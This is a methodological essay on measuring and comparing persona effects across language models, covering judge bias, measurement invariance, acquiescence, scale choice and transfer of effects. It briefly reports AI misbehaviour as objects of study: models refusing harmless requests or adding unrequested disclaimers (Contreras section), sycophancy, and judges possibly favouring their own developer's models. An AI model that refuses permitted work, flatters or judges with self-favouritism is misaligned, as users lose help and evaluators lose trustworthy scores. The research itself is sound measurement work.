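These variance shares describe raw scores. A persona effect is a difference between scores, as in Kaplan's before-and-after comparison, so the judge's constant bias cancels. That bias corresponds to the 33.4% share in the earnings calls. The judge's reactions to individual texts also average out if they are unrelated to the persona.

The judge's reaction to the persona itself can still bias the scores. Suppose a judge takes 10 points off the helpfulness score of any sarcastic reply, however good its advice. A persona that makes every reply sarcastic then lowers a model's score by 10 points because of the judge alone. When two models are compared, this penalty cancels out if both are sarcastic equally often. But if the persona makes 90% of one model's replies sarcastic and 40% of the other's, the penalty creates a 5-point difference between their persona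 effects.

A judge may also treat some models' writing more leniently than others'. *Hidden Measurement Error* acknowledges that its variance model has no term for the pairing of judge and tested model. Cross-model comparisons need that term more than any other. Gringras provides limited evidence on this, reporting that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 94.7% of sampled labels, and on 95.4% when Opus's own replies were left out. Including replies that Opus had both written and labelled therefore made little difference there, though an overall agreement rate could still miss favouritism in a few per cent of cases.

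### Choosing a scoring procedure

Every model and condition should have the same answer format, extraction program, judge instructions and retry limit. Identical code can still put some models at a disadvantage, as a first-letter rule would have done to Llama 4. Before the main run, the researcher should read raw replies from every combination of model and persona, starting with those the program couldn't parse. If a rule changes later, the researcher should rescore all the saved replies, including those from models that seemed unaffected. A study that makes claims about both choices and free-form advice needs to test every model in both formats and report the results separately.

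Where a judge is necessary, three from different developers are a sensible minimum. In the AILuminate example, moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by an estimated 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The researcher should also calculate the persona effect under each judge separately, because an effect that changes sign with the judge can't yet be attributed to the model. Averaging also has limits. When Boustanifar and Mansouri combined all seven models, the rankings of texts met a common reliability standard on ten of 13 measures, but the score levels met it on only five.

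Several judges can share a bias, so people need to score some of the replies as well. The sample should be random within each combination of model and condition, because an error that differs between these combinations is the kind that distorts a persona effect. Hiding the names of the model and persona from the raters helps, although the character's voice will usually give the persona away. The correction is simple:

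corrected score = judge's average on all replies + average of (human − judge) on the checked replies.

Suppose the judge calls 30% of one model's persona replies rude, and human raters checking a random sample of 100 find that it wrongly flagged 9 and missed 1. The corrected rate is 22%, and the sample adds a standard error of about 3 points. Checking the persona and control replies of two models this way takes 400 human ratings and would leave a standard error of about 6 points in the difference between the models' persona effects. That is enough to catch a badly biased judge but not to confirm a small difference between the effects. Gringras describes blinded human re-scoring as the stronger check on the open answers but did not do it. The audit of 30 open answers on bias relied on a language model.

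A report should treat refusals as an outcome and give each model's refusal rate under the persona and under the control. It should count refusals, claims that a question doesn't apply, and unreadable replies separately, since only unreadable replies are clearly a measurement fault. If the software retries, the report should also include first-attempt rates. It can then give the persona effect on the questions that every model answered in both conditions, along with bounds on the effect for the full set of questions. If a cautious persona raises refusals from 5% to 30% in one model and leaves them at 5% in another, that 25-point difference is itself a result, and it may well be larger than any difference in the remaining answers.

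## Putting scores from different models on one scale

Scores from two models can be hard to compare even when both models answer the same questions in the same format and the scoring procedure is sound. A 4 on a questionnaire item may reflect risk tolerance in one model and a habit of agreeing in the other. Even if the scores mean the same thing, it isn't obvious whether a rise from 5% to 15% is larger or smaller than one from 40% to 55%.

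### How an answer relates to a trait

Psychologists treat an answer as an imperfect sign of a trait that they can't observe directly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the relationship as

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The intercept is the average answer when the trait is at zero, which usually represents the average of a reference group. The loading is how many points the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Measurement invariance means that the relationship between trait and answer is the same in two groups or, here, in two models. Researchers usually test it in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

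| Level | What has to be equal | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which items belong to which trait | Saying that the same traits organise the answers, but no comparison of scores |
| Same loadings (metric) | Also how strongly each item responds to its trait | Comparing effects and correlations |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | Also the average answer to each item at a given trait level | Comparing average scores |

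*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data on human values, explains that equal loadings are enough for comparing effects because a one-unit increase in the trait then means the same thing in both groups.

In the invented example below, two models have the same risk tolerance, which is 0 with the control prompt and 1 with a bold persona.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
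|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy taking risks" | intercept 3.0, loading 0.8 | intercept 3.0, loading 0.8 |
| "I like trying new things" | intercept 2.6, loading 0.6 | intercept 3.4, loading 0.6 |
| Average score, control | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Average score, persona | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Model B scores 0.4 higher under both prompts, although neither model is more tolerant of risk. The whole difference comes from the second item, which model B rates 0.8 points higher, perhaps because its training favoured enthusiasm for anything new. Subtracting each model's control score removes this false difference and leaves a persona effect of 0.7 in both models.

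Subtraction doesn't remove a difference in loadings. If model B's loading on the second item were 0.2 instead of 0.6, its persona effect would be 0.5, and the persona would seem less effective on model B even though it had changed both models' risk tolerance equally. Comparing persona effects between models therefore requires equal loadings, and comparing raw scores also requires equal intercepts.

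Equal intercepts are hard to achieve even among people. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) found equal loadings but unequal intercepts between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, and warns against relying on differences in their averages. Some researchers think the standard is too strict. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values for language models, Welzel rejects the standard, while Sokolov found that Welzel's widely used index of human values fails to meet it across countries. Researchers studying personas can avoid much of this dispute by comparing effects, but they still have to defend the assumption that loadings are equal.

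### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and weight the items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the weights may not hold outside that population. The traits may not transfer either, since they summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another.

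They also argue that an average score in the human range is weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait. In one human reference sample, average scores on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answered 5 to every item would score 3, within that range, on a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reversed items.

The worked example is the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which belongs to open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

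This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Big Five describe differences between people, whereas repeated runs of one model under one set-up differ mostly by chance. A single person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human loadings either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they dropped 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them. They also say that earlier experiments, which used personas to create more variation, failed to find invariance between people and models.

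Sühr and colleagues' argument also applies to comparisons between models. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent, so a researcher can't assume that the average measures the same thing in two models with different training. They still accept benchmarks as a way to rank models on a fixed task. By the same reasoning, a researcher can report that a persona changed a model's answers to 60 questions without claiming that it changed the model's conscientiousness.

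### A trait or a way of answering

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a shared pattern in how models differ. They gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, values and well-being, with one item per request. For each questionnaire, they calculated one score per model, weighting the items by how the models' answers varied together. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models.

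That one combination captured 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, and the next captured 12.0%. The shares for individual answers could be quite different. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first combination at more than 0.5 in absolute value, including those on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. If two models differ on all three, a researcher may therefore have measured the same difference three times.

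The component may be a real trait of models, namely how readily they attribute experiences to themselves. Three people rated 300 of the items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (a standardised coefficient of 0.23, with the other properties held constant). When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the typical variance between models on an item fell by about 61%. Some of the largest falls were on items about mental imagery and empathy. This fits the idea that models differ more in what they claim about themselves than in what they expect of people, although asking for a typical answer would make answers more uniform anyway.

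The component could instead reflect a common answering style. Models that scored high on the component agreed less with items that would make the respondent look good, and this association was stronger, at −0.41. The six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component, so neither interpretation accounts for most of it. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that both contribute.

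None of the six properties captures acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Reversed items can detect it, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses them to compare 56 models with a human sample. Suppose a respondent's average answer is θ + b on normal items and −θ + b on reversed items before the researcher reverses the scores, where θ is the trait and b is the tendency to agree. If θ and b are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is

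σ²(b) − σ²(θ).

The correlation between answers to "I am tidy" and "I am messy" is negative if respondents differ mainly in how tidy they are, because those who agree with one statement disagree with the other, and positive if they differ mainly in how much they agree with any statement. Ignoring noise, a correlation of r means that the tendency to agree accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance.

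*GYROval* reports correlations from what appears to be the same study, ranging from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Agreement therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the variance among people and 81 to 90% among models.

This is strong evidence against comparing models on questionnaires that have only normal items. It is weaker evidence against comparing them on balanced questionnaires, because b, the tendency to agree, cancels when a researcher reverses half the items. The neuroticism scale in the study has 33 normal and 27 reversed items, so the average score is θ + 0.1b. But if the models barely differ in θ, the differences that remain after balancing may be mostly noise.

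Balancing also can't correct for a preference for flattering answers. A model that always gives the flattering answer agrees with "I am tidy" and disagrees with "I am messy", just as a tidy person would. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

### Whether self-descriptions match behaviour

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, looked for such evidence with a questionnaire made for models. If a Big Five score fails to predict what a model does, that may be because human traits describe models badly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five consistent traits, and the pattern was nearly identical in the two halves of the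 data.

He then collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and each of three judge models rated every reply except those from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
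| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Human ratings of the models' behavior partly agreed with those from judge models but hardly matched the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description, for example, placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

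The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which makes a close match unlikely. The correlations for single traits are much less certain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The human ratings were only moderately reliable, but after correcting for that, the correlations for every trait except verbosity were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

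Some of the gap may come from the question format. When Contreras replaced rating items with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the rating items (an average correlation of −0.07). The low match with behaviour could therefore reflect how models fill in rating scales, as well as how they describe themselves.

On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the judge models' ratings would have thought it fairly accurate.

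None of this involved personas. A persona that raises a model's score for boldness may well make its replies bolder, even if the score is useless for ranking different models. Contreras notes that Serapio-García and colleagues found that when they used prompts to change a model's personality scores, its generated text shifted as expected. That is a reason to trust score changes within one model more than score differences between models, but a study that makes claims about behaviour should still measure behaviour.

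### When the persona changes the items

A within-model comparison doesn't need two models to use a questionnaire in the same way. It needs one model to use it in the same way with the persona and with the control. For a single item, the persona effect is

loading × change in trait + change in intercept + change in loading × trait level with the persona,

plus noise. Only the part with the change in trait is what the researcher wants. The other two are zero if the persona leaves the item's meaning alone.

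A scale can work differently for different simulated groups or under different prompts. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and women. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, barely changed when the analysis required equal loadings (from 0.954 to 0.953), but fell to 0.932 when it also required equal intercepts. Researchers often treat a fall of more than 0.01 as a warning, so the simulated men and women probably answered some items differently even at the same trait level. Loadings can shift as well. When Plisiecki and colleagues told models to answer as a typical human, the items on which disagreement fell most also tended to lose more of their loading, though the association was weak (a rank correlation of −0.215).

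Translating a questionnaire raises the same problem, even without a persona. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models, all now old, 21 questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores differed from those in English by 5 to 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to the cultures behind the training text in each language. But translation can also make an item easier or harder to agree with, which changes its intercept, and we can't tell from the scores alone which happened. Xie and colleagues also found that a short instruction to answer as a person taking a test reduced the number of unanswered items and shifted the scores somewhat, while a more elaborate character shifted them more.

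Measuring agreement separately from the trait is a simple check for one common problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, does this by averaging the normal and reversed items on a scale from 0 to 1, before reversing any scores. In this invented example, the persona only makes the model more agreeable.

| Invented example | Control | Persona |
|---|---|---|
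| Normal items | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reversed items, as answered | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Agreement index | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Trait score after reversing | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The researcher would report a persona effect of 0.2 using only the normal items. When the reversed items are included, the trait score doesn't change, and the agreement index shows that the persona made the model agree more with items regardless of their content. The check works only if the questionnaire has enough reversed items, and it can't detect a persona that makes the model give more socially desirable answers.

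### The same effects in log odds

Even when the answers mean the same thing in both models, the size of an effect depends on the unit. In the invented example of the bold investor, the persona raised the share of risky choices from 5% to 15% in model A and from 40% to 55% in model B. The effect is larger in model B when measured in percentage points, but larger in model A when measured in log odds.

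| Invented example, log odds | Control | Persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2.94 | −1.73 | 1.21 |
| Model B | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The persona multiplied model A's odds of a risky choice by about 3.4 and model B's by about 1.8. If it had raised model B's log-odds by 1.21, as it did model A's, model B's rate of risky choices would have risen from 40% to 69%.

Both orders are correct. Someone responsible for the resulting investments should care about percentage points, which measure the increase in risky choices. There is good reason to prefer log odds when asking how strongly the persona pushes on a model's leaning, because the same push changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 100%. A push of 1 in log odds takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

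This problem long predates language models. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that a probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so researchers must say how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. For people, that relationship is usually a guess. It is less of a guess when a model chooses between two tokens, because the log odds are the difference between two logits the model computes. For a judgement about a whole reply, such as whether the advice was reckless, using log odds is again only a convenient assumption.

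Log odds are also not always better for testing a theory. *To transform or not to transform*, a paper on reaction times, gives an example in which a helpful cue speeds up younger adults by 100 milliseconds (from 700 to 600) and older adults by 130 (from 910 to 780). The two improvements are equal on a logarithmic scale, but the paper still argues for raw milliseconds because the theories being tested are about how long mental steps take.

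### Which interactions survive a change of scale

When two models are each tested with two prompts, an interaction between model and prompt is removable if rescaling the scores without changing their order can make the effect of changing the prompt equal in both models. The four scores are enough to tell whether this is possible. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn that removable interactions don't support clear conclusions about underlying processes.

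| Pattern | Invented example | Removable? |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, one model higher under both prompts | A: 5% to 15%; B: 40% to 55% | Yes |
| Same direction, but the models change places | A: 10% to 70%; B: 30% to 50% | No |
| Opposite directions | A: 30% to 50%; B: 60% to 40% | No |

Suppose a persona raises model A's score from 10% to 70% and model B's from 30% to 50%, so that the models switch order. Model A's range contains model B's, so any scale that preserves the order of scores will show a larger effect in model A. If the persona instead raises one model's score and lowers the other's, the effects will differ in direction on every such scale, so they can't be equal.

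Some earlier results pass this test. Switching from demographic to primed personas raised GPT-4.1's score and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's, so that interaction doesn't depend on the scale. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored higher with open answers than with multiple choice. Opus scored lower than GPT-5.2 with multiple choice but higher with open answers, so the format mattered more for Opus on any scale.

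The librarian result is less clear-cut. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than GPT-5.5 with and without the persona, so a change of scale could in principle remove the interaction. The librarian's effect on correctness was about 11 times as large in Opus in percentage points, and about three times as large in log odds calculated from the average scores (−1.76 against −0.57). The effect is larger in Opus on both scales, but "11 times as sensitive" would be accurate only for percentage points.

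Sampling error in a few answers can also make two models appear to switch ranks. Before calling an interaction crossed, a researcher should check that each of the differences that make it crossed is larger than chance would explain. If the effects are opposite, one effect's interval should lie entirely above zero and the other's entirely below it.

### Ceilings, floors and averages

Rohrer and Arslan write in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions can appear or vanish depending on the choice of scale, including when outcomes are yes-or-no or a scale has a ceiling and a floor. Log odds help when scores are near 0% or 100%, but not when they are exactly 0% or 100%, because the log odds are then infinite. For example, Llama 3.3 70B without a persona never followed the group in the disguised Asch task, so its log odds are minus infinity.

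The usual remedy for a zero count is to add a small number to every count, but the result depends heavily on that number. Suppose a model takes the risky option in 0 of 100 runs with the control and 4 of 100 with the persona. Adding 0.5 to the risky and safe counts gives a log odds ratio of 2.2, while adding 0.1 gives 3.8. In such a case, a researcher should report the counts instead of the ratio.

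A rating scale can run out entirely. If a model already answers 5 out of 5 with the control prompt, no formula can recover how much further the persona would have pushed it. The solution has to come from the design:

- Pilot the questions with the control prompt in every model, keep those that leave room in both directions everywhere, and then collect fresh control answers for the main study.
- Include a persona that pushes the other way, since a model at the ceiling for a bold persona still has room to become cautious.
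- Where the provider reveals probabilities, use them directly. A model that chooses the same option in all 100 runs may give it a probability of 0.99 with one prompt and 0.9999 with another.

Averaging shares over questions before converting them to log odds understates a persona's effect when the questions have different baselines. Suppose a model takes the risky option 5% of the time on one question and 95% on another, and a persona adds exactly 1 to the log odds of both. The shares become 12.5% and 98.1%, and their average rises from 50% to 55.3%. Calculated from those averages, the effect is 0.21 instead of 1. A model with more extreme answers to individual questions will therefore seem less affected than a model with moderate ones, even if the persona adds the same amount to the log odds of every question in both models. It is better to calculate the effect for each question and then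 average, or to fit a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each question. The 1.21 and 0.61 in the investor example are reliable only if each model's questions have similar baselines.

### Choosing and reporting the unit

Log odds aren't guaranteed to put different models on a common scale either. Lowering the temperature enlarges them, so an effect of 1.2 on a choice between two tokens at a temperature of 1 becomes 12 at a temperature of 0.1. Comparing models in log odds therefore requires using the same temperature for each. Even then, one model may have more extreme probabilities than another on every question, which enlarges all its effects. This could partly explain why the persona effects that Zhou and colleagues measured were often larger after post-training.

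Dividing an effect by the standard deviation, as is common in psychology, can make models harder to compare. If a researcher used the standard deviation across repeated runs, the result would mostly reflect how random each model's answers are. A half-point persona effect on the moral questionnaire would be about 1.6 standard deviations in DeepSeek V3 but about 50 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers hardly vary.

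One scale is enough when the claim is about a count, such as extra risky choices per 100 customers. One is usually also enough when all the scores lie between roughly 30% and 70%, because percentage points and log odds are nearly proportional in that range. Otherwise, a study that compares persona effects between models should report both percentage points and log odds. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* deals with a similar question, whether two drugs reinforce each other. It recommends log odds as the default for bounded data and at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

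The researcher should choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish the control and persona scores for every model, so that readers can calculate the effects in other units. If both scales rank the models in the same order, the researcher can report that. If the orders differ, as they do for the two investors, the statement "the persona affects model B more" is incomplete. It would be accurate to say that the persona added more risky choices in model B but raised the odds of a risky choice more in model A.

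## Testing whether a persona effect carries over

A persona effect measured in one model with one wording may not hold with another model or wording. "Carrying over" can mean three things, and the invented effects below illustrate the differences. Each figure is the change in log odds when one attribute of the persona goes from low to high.

| Invented effects, in log odds | Risk tolerance | Religiousness | Age |
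|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Every effect is positive, so the direction repeats in all three models. Model B's effects are all twice model A's, so the pattern across attributes repeats but the size doesn't. Model C has the same average effect as model A, 0.7, but no single multiplier turns A's effects into C's, so the pattern doesn't repeat. Readers can easily mistake evidence that the direction repeats for evidence that the size and pattern do too.

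### Agreement across seven models

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) report some of the best evidence of agreement. They gave seven models descriptions of an adult with low, moderate or high symptoms of ADHD, each in three wordings, and added a condition with no persona. In every run, the model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models then rated the workday description on an observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona prompt. The experiment produced 3,473 conversations. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the workday descriptions, and their averages agreed closely with the judge models' averages.

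| Source of variance | Self-report | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that persona expression generalises across models. Their data support this well for the direction of the effect. In all seven models, symptoms rose from the low to the moderate persona and again from the moderate to the high, in both the self-reports and the judges' ratings. The variance shares are much weaker evidence about whether the size of the effect generalises.

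One reason is that the personas span almost the whole scale. Self-reports averaged 1.2 with the low persona and 29.0 with the high one, and differences between models look small next to that 28-point gap. If the experiment had included only the moderate persona (average 18.5) and no persona (14.7), the same model behavior would have produced a persona share of about 17%, by a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations.

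The other reason is the equation behind the shares:

score = overall mean + persona + model + wording + residual.

The equation gives each model a single number that applies equally to every persona, and it has no term for the interaction, g(m, p). If a model scores higher than others with the moderate persona and lower with the high one, the two differences largely cancel in that number and end up in the residual. The published means suggest that this interaction accounts for about 2.2% of the total variance, which is a third of the residual and about seven times the share attributed to models.

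Four of the seven models show what the small percentages conceal.

| Self-reported symptoms | No persona | Moderate | High | Effect of moderate | Effect of high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 | 29.4 | −2.2 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 17.5 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.9 | 9.3 |

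The moderate persona averages 15.7 in Claude and 22.1 in gpt-oss. Compared with no persona, it lowers Claude's score and raises DeepSeek's by more than 10 points, so even the direction of the effect differs between models. Much of this difference comes from the no-persona control. Without a persona, the models described workdays with few symptoms, but most still scored at a moderate level on the questionnaire, perhaps because questions about restlessness have no clear answer for an AI assistant. In the judges' ratings, the moderate persona raised symptoms in every model, including Claude (by 7.4 points). Comparing the high persona with the low one avoids the empty prompt and gives self-report effects of 23.5 to 31.3 points across the seven models. The models agree fairly well on the size of this effect, although the scale's floor and ceiling leave them little room to differ when the personas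 are extreme.

Differences between wordings cancel in the same way. The wording that expressed each symptom as a rating out of 7 produced the lowest self-reports of the three for the moderate persona (15.1, against 19.3 and 21.1) and the highest for the high persona. It was also the only one to describe the moderate symptoms as "mild", so it may have described a milder person.

Which model responds more strongly to a persona can also depend on the task. In the single workday description, the high persona raised the judges' ratings by about 20 points in GPT-5.1 and 16 in Claude. In a second experiment, the models talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns, and by the end of the conversation the persona's effect was about 10 points in GPT-5.1 and 14 in Claude.

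### The same direction with different sizes

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* repeated some of its product tests with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash simulating the users. In one test, users asked a car assistant to cancel a stop on their route. Some personas volunteered their preferences and others revealed them only when asked. With all three models, the assistant satisfied preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often for personas that volunteered them. A home assistant likewise served users who prioritized comfort better than users who wanted devices to run for less time. But in another car assistant task, which involved a breakfast stop, the persona's effect depended on which model simulated the user.

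The sizes of the effects repeated less reliably. Two models played the same 400 clients of an accounting firm, who read an engagement letter before and after its payment and liability terms were revised. The revision raised acceptance by 28.5 points in GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.25 in Claude Opus 5. This is the effect of a letter rather than a persona, but the question of whether it carries over is the same. In a test of opening messages for a music service, one message increased trust by similar amounts in the two models, 0.25 and 0.23 points on a 7-point scale, but its effects on confidence about privacy differed more, with gains of 0.49 and 0.86.

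Individual answers agreed even less. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna simulated the same 1,000 potential customers of a remote inspection service. With both models, more than 92% of the customers who found the service relevant named distrust of the person doing the inspection as the main barrier. But when the researchers compared answers customer by customer, the two models' prices matched only 27% of the time. A company could reasonably test the finding about trust with real customers, but it would have no good reason to adopt either model's prices.

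Some of the agreement on direction was also easy to achieve. Three models would agree in direction a quarter of the time by chance alone, and some persona descriptions nearly contained the result. In a test with simulated reviewers of a clinical trial, the personas specified which aspects each profession reviews, so the pharmacists unsurprisingly put medication compatibility first in all three models. The researchers compared models only on selected cases, and in some of these the software also assembled the prompt differently for different models. They treat the shared directions as hypotheses for further testing, which seems right.

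### Predicting answers to new questions

Testing the pattern requires many attributes and a prediction that could prove wrong. Zhou and colleagues built a test from 57 attributes, including age, religion, sleep quality and hobbies. Each prompt contains a one-line persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", and a question with two possible answers.

They measured each attribute's effect in log odds in both the base and the post-trained checkpoint of seven pairs of open models, and then looked for a rule that turns one into the other. If x is an attribute's effect on a question in the base checkpoint, the simplest prediction for the post-trained checkpoint is

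ŷ = g·x,

with the same multiplier g for every attribute and question. They call this shared scaling. A richer rule gives each attribute its own multiplier for each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour), which makes 171 multipliers per pair.

More multipliers always fit the original data at least as well, so Zhou and colleagues fitted them on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Their score compares the squared errors with those of predicting no persona effect at all:

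Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy².

The full version weights the attributes and questions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting zero everywhere scores 0. Differences are in points, where one point is 0.01.

Shared scaling alone scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on the new questions. Separate multipliers improved on it significantly in only two of the seven pairs, by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, they cut the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds, or about 4%. So OLMo-3 has a modest pattern of its own that predicts new answers, while the other five pairs may have little pattern to carry over.

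### Borrowing a pattern from another model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the pattern carries over by using the multipliers from one pair (the source) to predict effects in another (the target). In this invented example, the source's multipliers are 3 for risk tolerance, 2 for religiousness and 1 for age, and every effect in the target's base checkpoint is 1.

| Invented example | Risk tolerance | Religiousness | Age | Squared error |
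|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects in the target | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | |
| Shared scaling: 2.0 for all | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Reuse, one parameter: 0.87 × source | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.35 |
| Reuse, two parameters: 1.8 + 0.1 × source | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| Refitting: a new multiplier for each | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 |

One-parameter reuse keeps the source's pattern and fits only its overall strength to the target. Here the pattern is mostly wrong for the target, so the prediction is worse than if the pattern were ignored. Two-parameter reuse can also shrink the differences between attributes. In this example it shrinks them to a tenth of their size, which makes it almost identical to shared scaling. Its low error comes from the target's own data, and the borrowed pattern contributes almost nothing. A researcher who compared two-parameter reuse only with one-parameter reuse, and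 not with shared scaling, would see a large improvement and could wrongly conclude that the pattern had carried over.

The refitted multipliers have no error in the table because the example tests them on the data they were fitted to. On new questions, they make errors too.

The real results resemble the example. Seven pairs allow 42 transfers from one pair to another. One-parameter reuse did worse than shared scaling in 40 of them, and significantly worse in 29, with a median loss of 1.9 points. Using two parameters removed all the significant losses but produced no significant gains. The median gain was 0.03 points, and in 39 of the 42 transfers the data rule out a gain of more than about one point. When one model was run at a lower numerical precision, a single transfer was barely significant. One-parameter reuse also did worse than shared scaling when the questions were asked through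 the models' chat interfaces, when the answer options were swapped, and on 45 more questions by a different writer.

In OLMo-3, which has the clearest pattern of its own, refitting significantly beat the patterns from all six other pairs, with one parameter or two, which is strong evidence that those patterns don't fit OLMo-3. The comparison is less informative for targets where refitting gave no significant gain, because no borrowed pattern could have shown much benefit. The borrowed patterns did contain some signal, since in 34 of the 42 transfers the real pattern did better than the average of patterns with the attributes shuffled.

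These multipliers describe how training changed each model, but persona researchers usually have no base checkpoint and want to predict one finished model's persona effects from another's. Zhou and colleagues tested this too, by multiplying the source model's effects on each new question by one number fitted to the target model. The median Q² was 0.47, meaning that the predictions removed about half of the squared error of predicting no effect. Q² ranged from 0.38 to 0.70, with the highest value coming from two models trained from the same base checkpoint. Another model's persona effects therefore help with prediction, but they leave too much error to replace measuring the new model.

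### New wordings, examples and countries

Zhou and colleagues also kept the model and changed the prompt. They described the persona in the third person and asked which answer "the respondent" would select. In a separate test, they kept the original wording and replaced the four worked examples before each question.

After rewording, refitting significantly beat one-parameter reuse in all six pairs tested, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, and significantly beat two-parameter reuse in three of them. Refitting won again for OLMo-3 and Tülu on a further template, with the template and judging rule both fixed before the run. In Qwen3, the old pattern still improved on shared scaling by about a point after rewording.

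The effect of rewording is easier to judge within finished models, where no base checkpoint is involved. This table shows how well persona effects under the old wording predict those under the new wording.

| Q² on new questions | Old effects unchanged | One multiplier | Separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
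| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

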